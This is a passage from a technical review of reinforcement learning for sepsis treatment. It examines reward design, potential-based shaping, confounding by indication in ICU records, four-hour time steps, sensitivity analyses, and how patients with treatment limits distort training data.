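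Without a discount, the rewards for a stay add up to the log-odds at the start minus the log-odds at the end, whether or not the patient lived. A patient who died after good final measurements scores as well as a survivor with the same measurements. The network classified 73.1% of test cases correctly, so such mismatches would be common. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had optimised low mortality risk "rather than mortality itself" because they could not reliably evaluate policies on actual deaths.

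*Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* uses the same log-odds but penalises the learner for the level of risk at every step instead of rewarding a change in risk. A patient who spends two days at high risk and then recovers ends up with a worse score than one who recovers at once, even if both survive.

Both the SOFA formula and the log-odds formula use measurements as a stand-in for survival. Raghu and colleagues chose SOFA and lactate as indicators of health because they wanted to improve survival, and Peng and colleagues' predictor summarises how measurements were associated with deaths under ordinary care. Neither reward gives a patient's comfort or later independence any value of its own.

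### Which additions leave the best policy unchanged

An intermediate reward can speed up learning, but it can also change what the learner is trying to achieve. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it does not. Take any function Φ of the patient's state, called a potential, and add to each step the reward

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

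The best policy then stays the same, provided Φ is zero in the end states. Each step adds the potential of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts it. The added terms cancel except for −Φ of the first state, which is fixed before anyone chooses a treatment. The same holds from any later state, so every action value in state *s* shifts by −Φ(*s*) and the ranking of treatments does not change.

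For example, if Φ is −0.125 times the SOFA score and γ is 1, the woman's scores of 9, 9 and 7 produce added rewards of 0 and 0.25, and the move from 7 to the end state adds 0.875, for a total of 1.125. For a patient who starts at 9, worsens to 14 and dies, the added rewards are −0.625 and 1.75, which also total 1.125. The added rewards give the learner earlier information about each patient's course without favouring any course over another.

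Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Without more knowledge of the process, any other change to the rewards may alter the best policy, except multiplying them all by a positive number. They attributed some well-known failures of added rewards to such changes. In one, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

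Riachi and colleagues concluded that neither Raghu's nor Peng's reward has the required form. Raghu's SOFA-change term comes close, but it lacks the discount factor and the final adjustment (the 0.875 and 1.75 in the example), so ending the record with a low score raises the total reward. The deduction for an unchanged score is not a difference of potentials.

The lactate term departs furthest from the rule. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts only 2.00 points, because tanh caps the penalty, while each fall adds 1.52, for a total of 6.09. Lactate is back where it started, but the reward has risen by 4.09 points before discounting, more than a quarter of the reward for survival. The formula allows this, just as the cyclist's reward allowed riding in circles, but nobody has shown that a sepsis policy exploits it.

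Peng's reward falls outside the theorem for another reason: it replaces the survival reward instead of adding to it. If it followed Ng and colleagues' rule in full, all policies would score the same. It can rank policies mainly because it omits the final adjustment, so the total depends on the last predicted risk.

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under a mortality-only reward, so it keeps that reward's faults. It would not have helped the AI Clinician, which solves its equations exactly and so already carries the final reward back to every earlier step. It may help a neural network that has to approximate action values from few outcomes. Riachi and colleagues suggest using a patient's predicted risk of death as the potential, and note that a poorly chosen potential does not improve efficiency.

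### Short-term goals or long-term survival

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the AI Clinician's reward was wrong for decisions about fluids and vasopressors. These treatments correct low blood pressure within minutes or hours but do not cure the infection. They wrote that a learner given no reward for blood pressure cannot learn how the treatments affect it, and may recommend a vasopressor for a patient whose pressure is normal. They built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both treatments, using one-hour steps. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during a long period when mean pressure was below the recommended 65 mm Hg.

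Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one "cherry-picked" case proved little. The patient's clinicians had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressor, so something missing from the data probably explained the case. On the general question, they relied on the trials already mentioned, in which short-term measurements could improve while survival worsened.

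Some of those trials support the claim better than others. The best example is a 2000 trial of ventilator settings, in which larger breaths improved oxygen levels at first but resulted in more deaths. The main trial of blood pressure targets, from 2014, found no significant difference in mortality. That is a reason to doubt that a higher pressure helps, but not evidence that aiming for one kills patients.

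Jeter and colleagues' claim about learning is also too strong. Blood pressure is one of the variables that define the AI Clinician's states, so the transition counts can include a vasopressor's effect on blood pressure whatever the reward. The reward determines only whether pressure matters for its own sake or because it predicts survival. The coarse four-hour step, which Jeter and colleagues also criticised, better explains a missing link between vasopressors and blood pressure. If a vasopressor restores pressure within one step, the record may show the drug being given at normal pressure.

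The critics, Jeter, Lehman and colleagues, later built a system that used both short-term rewards and survival. In *Learning to Treat Hypotensive Episodes in Sepsis Patients*, they rewarded each hour with a weighted sum of changes in SOFA, the duration of low blood pressure, urine output and a term for mean blood pressure above 65, then adjusted the weights to maximise estimated survival. The resulting policy's estimated survival gain was about 3 percentage points, against 1.2 for a version that learned only from short-term rewards and 1.3 for one that imitated clinicians. The full version had an advantage in this comparison because the team had tuned it on the same kind of survival estimate.

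The two sides' systems also recommended different treatments. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave, while the critics' system recommended more fluid and, on average, less vasopressor. Both teams used MIMIC-III and estimated that more patients would survive under their system's recommendations. Their patients, time steps and algorithms also differed, so the difference in treatment cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

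### Experiments that change the reward

A fairer test changes the reward and keeps everything else the same. In 2020, Lu, Shahn and colleagues, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tried this with a Dueling Double DQN, a neural network that estimates separately how good a patient's state is and how much each treatment adds. They used 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, one-hour steps and five training runs per setting. The baseline reward was the change in log-odds of death within 30 days. The alternative combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay:

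- *U* = log[1 + (24 − final SOFA) / *C*] if the patient lived for at least a year
- *U* = log[1 + hours survived / 8,760] if not

The constant *C* sets how much the final SOFA score matters, and the team intended a large *C* to make survival time decisive. At every value they tested, the long-term reward led to high doses of fluid more often than the baseline did. With *C* at 100, the policy chose the maximum fluid level 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline and 10% for clinicians. Results also varied more between training runs.

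The formula as printed has a serious flaw at *C* = 100. A patient who survives the year scores at most log 1.24, or 0.22, while one who dies on day 100 scores 0.24 and one who dies on day 364 scores 0.69. If the team used the formula as printed, the learner received a higher reward when patients died late than when they survived. Survivors score highest when *C* is small, but the tendency towards more fluid appeared there too, so the flaw cannot explain the whole result. The team also trained for only 15,000 steps in this experiment, compared with 100,000 elsewhere, which may have contributed to the instability.

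With the same reward, the baseline policy withheld vasopressors at 27% to 48% of time points, depending only on the random seed used in training. The policies had similar estimated values. Without repeated runs, a difference of that size between two rewards could therefore be due to the seed alone.

Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by using the AI Clinician's method, which solves the model exactly. They built two versions from 20,496 intensive-care stays. One used 90-day survival alone, and the other also deducted a point for every mm Hg by which mean pressure fell below 65. A patient at 58 thus cost the learner 7 points per step. When pressure was low, the two policies recommended very different treatment:

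| Recommendation when mean pressure was low | Survival only | Survival and pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor, 0.08–0.20 µg/kg/min | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor, 0.20–0.45 µg/kg/min | 12.6% | 23% |
| Vasopressor, above 0.45 µg/kg/min | 8.6% | 13.7% |

The quickest way to escape the pressure penalty is to give a high dose of vasopressor, which is the behaviour Gottesman and colleagues had warned about. Drudi and colleagues still judged the pressure version better because the lower confidence bound on its value was 88.64, against 86.01, even though the penalty could only lower its reward.

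Within the model, adding a penalty cannot produce a policy with better survival than the survival-only policy, which is optimized for survival alone. The reversed ranking on the test records must therefore come from a mismatch between the model and those records or from error in the estimates. The pressure term may have corrected some mistakes in a model based on limited data, as the team's account would suggest. But without a discount, the gap amounts to only 1.3 percentage points of survival, and scoring both policies under the same reward would have made the comparison clearer.

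Results can vary widely even among intermediate rewards. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares seven, all built from diagnostic criteria for sepsis. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, against 14.5% for clinicians. The best reward combined two components, one of which gave the worst result when used alone. Adding a third component to the best reward raised estimated mortality to 12.2%. The lowest of seven such estimates is likely to be low partly by chance. Tan and colleagues used a stricter design in 2026. They trained every policy with the same algorithm, network and settings, so that only the reward differed between the mortality-only version, a SOFA and lactate version and others.

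### Using mortality to judge a reward

*medR* leaves mortality out of the reward and uses mortality to choose between candidate rewards instead. A language model selects the measurements that matter for a disease and writes many reward functions as code. Each function rewards a rise in a health potential, which weights recent measurements more than old ones and shrinks over time, and subtracts a penalty for the dose. *medR* takes the formula for the change in potential from Ng and colleagues but does not claim their guarantee, because there is no underlying survival reward whose optimal policy could be preserved.

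The team then checks whether each function gives high totals to past patients who did well, low totals where the measurements were out of date, and high totals where patients improved on small doses. For the first check, a patient's outcome score is 1 for survival plus the share of steps at which the SOFA score stayed close to its level on admission, so mortality is only part of the standard. As printed, the rule treats a large improvement in SOFA like a large deterioration, so a survivor who stayed at 12 throughout would outscore one who recovered from 12 to 2.

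For sepsis, the team trained policies on 7,501 MIMIC-IV patients and compared their rewards with three common designs. Among survivors, the policy trained on intensive-care survival alone matched clinicians' treatment at 25.4% of steps, compared with 27.5% for the policy trained on SOFA changes and 27.7% for the best *medR* policy. The team took the survival-only policy's lower match rate as evidence that survival alone is too noisy a signal. This evidence is weak, because a policy that improved on clinicians' treatment would also have to differ from it.

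They also estimated each policy's value under a common reward, generated by a language model not used in training. The survival-only policy scored −45.3, the SOFA policy −13.1 and the *medR* policy −12.4, while clinicians scored −54.5. The confidence intervals of the SOFA and *medR* policies overlap, so *medR*'s advantage over the much simpler SOFA reward is uncertain. Both scored far higher than the survival-only policy, but a higher score under this generated reward does not establish that a policy would keep more patients alive.

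## How treatment records mislead the learner

Clinicians give the most treatment to the patients they think most likely to die. In hospital records, heavy treatment and death therefore occur together even when the treatment helps. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication. It is a particular problem for a mortality-only reward because a patient's initial condition usually affects survival much more than the choice of dose does.

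### An effective treatment that looks deadly

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients are severely ill and the other 800 are mildly ill. Clinicians treat most of the severe patients and few of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 | 80 (50%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Mild | 40 | 2 (5%) | 760 | 76 (10%) |
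| All | 200 | 82 (41%) | 800 | 100 (12.5%) |

Treatment lowers mortality by ten percentage points in severe patients and by five in mild ones. Yet in the group as a whole, 41% of treated patients die, against 12.5% of untreated ones, because 80% of the treated patients are severely ill, compared with 5% of the untreated. Comparing the overall death rates therefore mostly compares severe illness with mild illness.

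The death rates within each group show the actual effect of treatment. If clinicians treated all 1,000 patients, 100 severe and 40 mild patients would die. If they treated nobody, 120 severe and 80 mild patients would die. Treating everyone would therefore save 60 lives, although the overall percentages suggest that it would kill hundreds.

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an extreme example in which a naive program could identify any drug as a cause of death because healthy people do not receive it. Gottesman and colleagues point out that the sickest sepsis patients may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse, which makes early fluids look harmful.

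### The same error in an action value

A learner makes this mistake when its state does not distinguish severe patients from mild ones. The next table uses the AI Clinician's rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a single decision and no discounting.

| State | Value of treating | Value of not treating | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe patients only | 0 | −20 | Treat |
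| Mild patients only | 90 | 80 | Treat |
| Merged, as estimated from the records | 18 | 75 | Do not treat |
| Merged, true values | 72 | 60 | Treat |

The learner treats everyone when the states are separate, but treats no one when they are merged. It predicts that 12.5% of patients would die under the no-treatment policy, when 20% would. The clinicians in the example lost 182 patients, or 18.2%, so the new policy appears to prevent 57 deaths but would cause 18 more. A larger database would not correct the error, because a million patients in the same proportions would produce the same wrong values of 18 and 75, only with more precision.

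In a model with many steps, the error enters through the transition counts. When a state mixes patients of different severity, the treated patients move to worse states more often because more of them were severely ill, and the Bellman equation carries this apparent harm back to earlier decisions. The AI Clinician's published results may show this error. In most of its 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' policy, a result that Jeter and colleagues said "does not pass the smell test". They attributed it to the scoring method and the large share of healthier patients in the data, but confounding by indication would produce the same pattern.

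### Why more variables help only so far

If the hospital records severity, the learner can avoid this problem by putting severe and mild patients in different states. A rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose a blood test is positive in 75% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, while clinicians still judge severity at the bedside. Among patients with a positive test, 49% of the treated and 24% of the untreated die. Among patients with a negative test, 29% and 11% do. Treatment still looks harmful in both states, so the learner still rejects it.

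Adding variables therefore helps only as far as they capture what clinicians acted on. Off-policy evaluation normally assumes that the recorded history includes everything that influenced both clinicians' choices and the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider this assumption almost always false for records of human decisions. Clinicians use what they see and what patients tell them, and little of that reaches the database in a usable form. Emergency patients may have no earlier record at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the recognition of sepsis, and so the first antibiotics, while also making death more likely. A treatment limit that is missing from the state is another hidden cause, because patients with one receive less treatment and are more likely to die.

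Treatments can also be missing from the record. If a nurse gives fluid and nobody enters it, the learner attributes the outcome to a lower dose than the patient received. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) developed an evaluation method that accounts for such hidden actions and applied it to 500 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III. Always giving intravenous fluid did best, with an estimated total SOFA score of 62.1 over 20 steps, compared with 68.6 for never giving it. But the sample included only stays with all 20 steps recorded, which would exclude patients who died early.

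### The 2021 finding of bias against treatment

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reported that confounding by indication had biased learned policies against aggressive treatment. The study used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with 335,703 transitions between four-hour steps. Its model had 200 states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The main version used a mortality-only reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death.

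The team traced the bias to states that mixed sicker and healthier patients, as in the invented example. To look for such mixing, they compared vasopressor doses within each of the 15 states where septic shock was most common. When they formed the states by ordinary clustering, patients in shock received clearly higher doses than other patients in the same state, so clinicians must have been acting on differences between patients that the states did not capture.

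Their correction had two parts. First, they applied canonical correlation analysis before clustering, so that measurements related to treatment and survival counted for more. Ordinary clustering gives every measurement the same weight, so two patients can be assigned to the same state because many unimportant values match. Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted combinations of a patient's measurements that correlate as strongly as possible with another set of variables, here the clinicians' treatment, whether the patient survived, and whether the patient met the definition of sepsis or septic shock. The team then clustered patients on the five strongest combinations.

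The second change was to add the fluid and vasopressor doses from the previous 12 hours to the state. A mean pressure of 70 has a different meaning in a patient who needs a high dose of norepinephrine to maintain it than in one who needs none.

After the correction, shock and non-shock patients fell into separate states more often, and those who still shared a state received more similar doses. This supports the team's explanation but does not show how much bias the correction removed, because their main text compares the states before and after, not the recommended doses. Part of the original difference also came from the definition of shock, which required that a patient had received a vasopressor.

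The corrected policy's results suggest that some bias remained. A policy of minimal fluid and no vasopressor had about the same estimated value as the clinicians' policy, which is hard to believe for patients with sepsis. The learned policy's fluid doses were closer to minimal treatment than to clinicians' doses. It also recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them, but the highest fluid volumes more often in septic shock.

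The correction also leaves the learner with few doses to compare when everyone in a state received nearly the same one. Bias in the data does not guarantee a cautious policy either, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

### What a four-hour step hides

Records can also mislead the learner about the order of events when a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers within one four-hour step. Suppose mean pressure averages 76 between 6:00 and 10:00. It is 75 at 10:00 and falls to 50 at 11:00, when a nurse starts norepinephrine. It returns to 75 at 12:00 and reaches 80 at 13:00. The average for the 10:00 to 14:00 step is 70, so the record doesn't show the period of dangerously low pressure.

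Researchers can pair this average with the treatment in two ways, and both misrepresent what happened:

- **State and treatment from the same window.** The record shows a vasopressor given at a pressure of 70, which is above the usual target of 65. The state already includes the recovery that the drug produced, so the patient looks as if she hardly needed it.
- **State from the window before the treatment.** The record shows a pressure of 76, then a vasopressor, then a pressure of 70. The fall that prompted the treatment now looks like its result.

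The second method, which Sun and Tang adopted, avoids using information from after the treatment. But it can make an effective drug look harmful, which adds to the effect of confounding by indication.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured this reversal in MIMIC-IV patients receiving insulin. They identified glucose readings that preceded an insulin dose change. When the reading and the dose change fell in the same window, the second method reversed their apparent order in over 70% of cases, and wider windows made the problem worse.

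They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator. A simulated clinician chose insulin doses at irregular intervals, producing the training records. They trained three learning algorithms on the original records and on versions averaged over two or four hours, then ran the resulting policies in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Estimates based on the averaged records did not reveal this failure and were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results the policies achieved.

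These effects may differ in size in sepsis, because the simulator has fewer measurements than an intensive-care record and spaced decisions at random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Even so, vasopressors work within minutes, so a four-hour average can easily hide the response to them. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times of decisions and using a model that allows for unequal intervals. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had resampled their data to regular time steps, and only one explicitly modelled irregular timing.

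A simpler remedy is to shorten the time step. Sun and Tang compared four step sizes on the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays. They converted actions between step sizes and tested each policy on all four versions of the data, so that every policy was scored on the same tests.

On hourly test records, the policies learned with steps of one, two, four and eight hours scored 95.8, 96.3, 97.6 and 93.3, compared with 94.1 for clinicians. Sun and Tang favoured the shorter steps because the four-hour policy's score had an effective sample size of only about 26 patients. On four-hour test records, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. When the team used a neural network to model clinicians' habits during training, the eight-hour policy scored highest on hourly records, again with a small effective sample size. The study gives some support to shorter steps but does not settle the choice. Shorter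 steps also mean more decisions per patient, and a hidden cause can influence treatment at each one.

### What methods for hidden causes can deliver

When the records omit severity, no calculation can establish whether the treatment in the invented example helps or harms. The 1,000 outcomes fit a world where all patients are alike and treatment kills as well as they fit one where there are two kinds of patient and treatment saves lives. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche et al., 2023) calls the disagreement between such worlds delphic uncertainty. Unlike ordinary statistical error, it does not shrink as the database grows.

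Pace and colleagues train several models that all fit the records but make different assumptions about the hidden cause. For each treatment in each state, their method lowers the estimated action value in proportion to how much the models' estimates of that value differ. The learner then tends to avoid treatments that look good only under some assumptions. They report better policies on a sepsis benchmark and on hospital records. A hidden cause unlike any represented in the models can still mislead the learner.

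#### Sensitivity bounds

A sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the strength of the hidden cause and calculates the best and worst values a policy could have within that limit. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as a number, Γ. If two patients have identical recorded histories but differ in some unrecorded way, their odds of being given one treatment rather than another can differ by a factor of at most Γ. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the invented example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 19 for mild ones, so Γ would have to be 76. Real records capture part of a patient's severity, so Γ can be smaller.

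Even a small Γ can cause large errors over many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues constructed a case in which treatment has no effect and a hidden factor alone decides the outcome. Half of all patients have the factor and survive, while the rest die. With Γ at 1.5, clinicians treat patients who have the factor 55% of the time at each step and the others 45% of the time. After one decision, 55% of treated patients survive, slightly more than the 50% who survive overall. But among patients treated at all 18 steps of a 72-hour record, 97% survive, compared with under 3% of those never treated, so the useless treatment looks almost perfect. This is close to a worst case, because in practice a patient's changing measurements would gradually reveal some of the hidden factor.

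Useful bounds therefore require a stronger assumption. Namkoong and colleagues assumed that a hidden cause affected only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival, and that staff then followed the recorded measurements. They tested this on a sepsis simulator in which giving antibiotics at once was the better policy. In one test, they generated records with a Γ of 5, and their bounds correctly identified the better policy because they separated the two policies up to a Γ of 5.6. A simpler bound failed above 1.75. The assumption is reasonable for a first dose of antibiotics but much less so for fluids and vasopressors, which clinicians adjust repeatedly at the bedside. The team also found estimation difficult beyond ten steps, and the AI Clinician's average is about 14.

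The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends acting on a policy only where the lower bound on its value exceeds a set threshold. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation that gives a wide range of possible values until researchers have collected data that resolve the confounding. It treats a narrow range as grounds for trust, which is justified only if the assumed limit on confounding was high enough.

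Choosing the limit is still the weak point. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the tightest possible bounds for a given limit, but describes the choice of limit as unresolved and likely to need expert knowledge. One approach is to measure how strongly the recorded variables influence treatment and assume that the hidden one is comparable. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) applies a related idea in a sepsis simulator where diabetes is the hidden cause. It uses the most sensitive observed vital sign as a stand-in for diabetes, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. Researchers can check the stand-in against the true hidden cause in a simulator, but not in hospital records.

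#### E-values

An E-value measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the invented example, treated patients die 3.28 times as often as untreated ones, which gives an E-value of 6.0. A hidden cause would have to be linked to both treatment and death by risk ratios of at least about 6 to account for the whole association. Severe illness meets this high threshold, since it is 16 times as common among treated patients and raises mortality at least sixfold. An E-value does not indicate whether such a cause exists, so interpreting it depends on what clinicians know about the disease.

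A large E-value can also accompany a different kind of error. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose drugs that prevent further clots after a stroke. In data from 35,744 patients, with a reward based on disability after one year, the learned policy appeared to beat physicians by 0.0133 points, with an E-value of 11.44. When Rhee subtracted from each patient's reward the outcome predicted from information available before treatment, the difference fell to −0.0004.

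A patient's prognosis before treatment doesn't depend on which policy follows, so subtracting it should lower the value of both policies equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Instead the gap disappeared, which suggests that the evaluation had credited the learned policy with differences between patients. This error made the learned policy look better, unlike the one in the invented example, which made treatment look worse. The E-value did not reveal the problem, but Rhee had calculated it in a non-standard way, from the gain divided by its standard error. That ratio rises as an estimate becomes more precise, even if the hidden confounding stays the same. Subtracting the prognosis also corrects only for causes that the hospital recorded.

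#### Negative controls

Researchers can look for hidden differences between groups by testing for an effect that cannot exist. A negative outcome is one that the treatment could not have changed, such as kidney function measured before the first dose. If treated patients appear to do worse on that measure, the groups already differed. A negative exposure is a treatment or rule that should not affect the real outcome. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of test, found no association in either, and reported an E-value of 1.46.

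A negative control can detect only hidden causes that also affect the control. In the invented example, severe illness would probably show up in the earlier kidney results, but a patient's decision to refuse vasopressors might not, even though it changes both the treatment and the chance of survival.

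## Patients with treatment limits in the data and the trials

Like other hidden causes, a decision to limit treatment affects both the dose and the chance of survival, but it also changes what clinicians are trying to achieve. Suppose a man with septic shock and advanced cancer decides, with his family and doctors, that he wants no more life support. Staff stop his norepinephrine and treat his pain and breathlessness, and he dies that evening. Although his clinicians did what he asked, the AI Clinician's reward function gives his record a score of −100, and a learner trained on it counts stopping norepinephrine as a step towards failure.

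### How often intensive-care deaths follow a limit

Most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit treatment. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* summarises the Ethicus study of 31,417 patients in 37 European units, where clinicians had limited treatment for 76% of those who died. Ethicus is more than twenty years old, and the review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports that limits have become more common over time. They may be especially common in sepsis. *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients* cites a study that linked septic shock and pneumonia to more decisions to forgo life support.

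Whether clinicians withdraw treatment depends on local custom as well as illness. Among patients in the Ethicus study who died or had a treatment limit, clinicians withdrew treatment from 5% to 69%, depending on the country. Training data from places where clinicians withdraw treatment early will therefore contain more deaths after low doses than data from places where they rarely withdraw it, even if the patients and the effects of the drugs are the same.

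Some patients with treatment limits survive. The review of very old patients describes a study of 5,021 people aged 80 or over in 21 European countries, in which clinicians had withheld some treatment from 15.0% and withdrawn it from 12.2%. According to the review, survival after a limit has improved, so a researcher who excluded everyone with a limit would also exclude survivors.

### The AI Clinician's exclusion rule

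Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment. They reasoned that decisions for these patients no longer aimed at survival and would teach the system the wrong actions. They inferred withdrawal if a patient had received a vasopressor at some point, was no longer receiving one when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that time.

The rule uses the patient's death to decide whether to exclude the record, so it can hide deaths that the treatment caused. In a hypothetical example, clinicians stop vasopressors in 100 patients near the end of data collection. Sixty recover, 30 die under comfort care, and 10 die because stopping was a mistake. All 40 deaths occur within 24 hours, so the rule removes all 40 records.

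| Patients the learner sees | Deaths after stopping | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 |
| Those left after the rule | 0 of 60 (0%) | 100 |
| Only those treated for survival | 10 of 70 (14%) | 71 |

The learner needs the last row, but the drug record does not distinguish the 10 mistaken deaths from the 30 expected ones. Suppose 5% of the 70 patients treated for survival would have died if clinicians had continued the vasopressor. Continuing is then worth 90 and stopping 71, but the rule raises the apparent value of stopping to 100, so the learner recommends stopping, the more dangerous choice.

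Keeping all 100 patients can cause the opposite mistake. If 20% of the 70 would have died with the vasopressor continued, perhaps from its side effects, continuing has a value of only 60 and stopping is better. But a learner trained with all the deaths included would value stopping at 20 and recommend continuing.

The rule's effect on the real AI Clinician was probably much smaller. If the drug is stopped by mistake and blood pressure falls, staff normally restart it, and patients receiving it when data collection ends stay in the data. The team's exclusions removed a total of 11.6% of the eligible MIMIC-III patients, and withdrawal was only one of the reasons.

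### The deaths that the rule misses

Many withdrawals do not involve a vasopressor. *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* covers 8,907 intensive-care patients in Singapore. Clinicians withdrew life support from 551 of them. They withdrew the ventilator from 495 and vasopressors or other heart-supporting drugs from only 164. In Ethicus, 41% of patients with a treatment limit were not receiving vasopressors when clinicians first set the limit. The rule may work better in septic shock, where most patients need vasopressors.

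The AI Clinician's MIMIC-III records end at most 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, so if clinicians withdraw treatment on day 10, the patient stays in the data and counts as a death by day 90. Counting that death is partly justified, because clinicians often withdraw treatment when it has failed, and poor early dosing may have contributed to the failure. Removing every death after a withdrawal would hide some of the harm the learner is supposed to detect.

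Patients whose treatment limit excludes vasopressors from the start cannot meet the rule, because they never receive one. Their records show low blood pressure, no vasopressor and often death, which makes withholding the drug look deadly. This is the reverse of confounding by indication, in which the patients who die have received the most treatment. But the rule can also make stopping the drug look safe, so the net effect of treatment limits on the recommended dose is hard to predict.

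In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, acknowledged that some end-of-life patients had remained in the data. They had defined four hazardous decisions, one of which was to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with a mean pressure below 55. Clinicians had done this at 15,630 (54%) of the 29,089 time points with such low pressure. The study counted this decision as unsafe even for patients receiving comfort care, for whom it is the right one. Festor and colleagues wrote that these patients had inflated the number of unsafe decisions and distorted what the system learned.

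Dying patients probably do not explain most of that 54%. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores, low lactate and no sedation. The team suggested that clinicians had tolerated it in patients who were otherwise relatively well.

The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, and the new version recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. The penalty makes sense for patients treated for survival, but it also penalises comfort care for the end-of-life patients still in the data, even before they die.

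### What the databases record about limits

Hospitals record a patient's code status, the order that tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation. The public databases include some of these entries, so researchers do not have to infer treatment limits from vasopressor doses. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) used them to find patients receiving comfort measures only. It identified 973 in its MIMIC-III sample from bedside charts and 2,593 in its eICU sample from care plans.

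Code status entries in MIMIC-IV have dates and times. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, compared each patient's code status in the first 24 hours with later changes. Two researchers searched the records for terms such as "code status" and "DNR" (do not resuscitate) to find out how the changes came about.

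*Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* used three categories of treatment limits from the ordering system of the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data: no resuscitation but a breathing tube allowed, neither resuscitation nor a breathing tube, and comfort measures only. None of them identifies a patient who refuses vasopressors but wants other active treatment. Stanford's hospital also has a partial code for specific limits, such as no chest compressions, according to *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments*. These orders mostly concern cardiac arrest or a breathing tube, so a patient with one may still receive full doses of fluid and vasopressor, and that patient's record remains useful for learning about both treatments.

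A category also does not record why clinicians set the limit. One patient may have refused further treatment that could have worked, while another may have wanted everything possible but had no realistic chance of recovery. If both records contain the same order, a learner can infer little from it about either patient's goals.

### How later sepsis systems handled limits

Some later systems followed the AI Clinician in removing these patients. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) applied the same conditions to MIMIC-III, excluded admissions in which treatment was withdrawn, and made survival the only goal. *medDreamer* (2025) also excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn, leaving 21,233 in its MIMIC-IV sample, and used 90-day mortality. Neither system gives the learner a patient's code status. The first uses the AI Clinician's variables, which do not include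 it, and *medDreamer* describes its 40 features as physiological.

Two other studies do not list withdrawal of treatment among their exclusions. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) used 19,611 MIMIC-III patients, and *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used 6,188 from MIMIC-IV. Both counted deaths within 48 hours of the final observation, when many deaths follow a withdrawal.

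Withdrawal is a particular problem for these two studies because they look for dead ends, states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. Suppose clinicians always withdraw treatment from patients with a certain pattern of organ failure, and all of those patients die. The state looks like a dead end, but the records cannot show whether some patients would have survived with continued treatment. A warning based on that state could encourage clinicians to withdraw treatment from the next such patient, whose death would then seem to confirm the warning.

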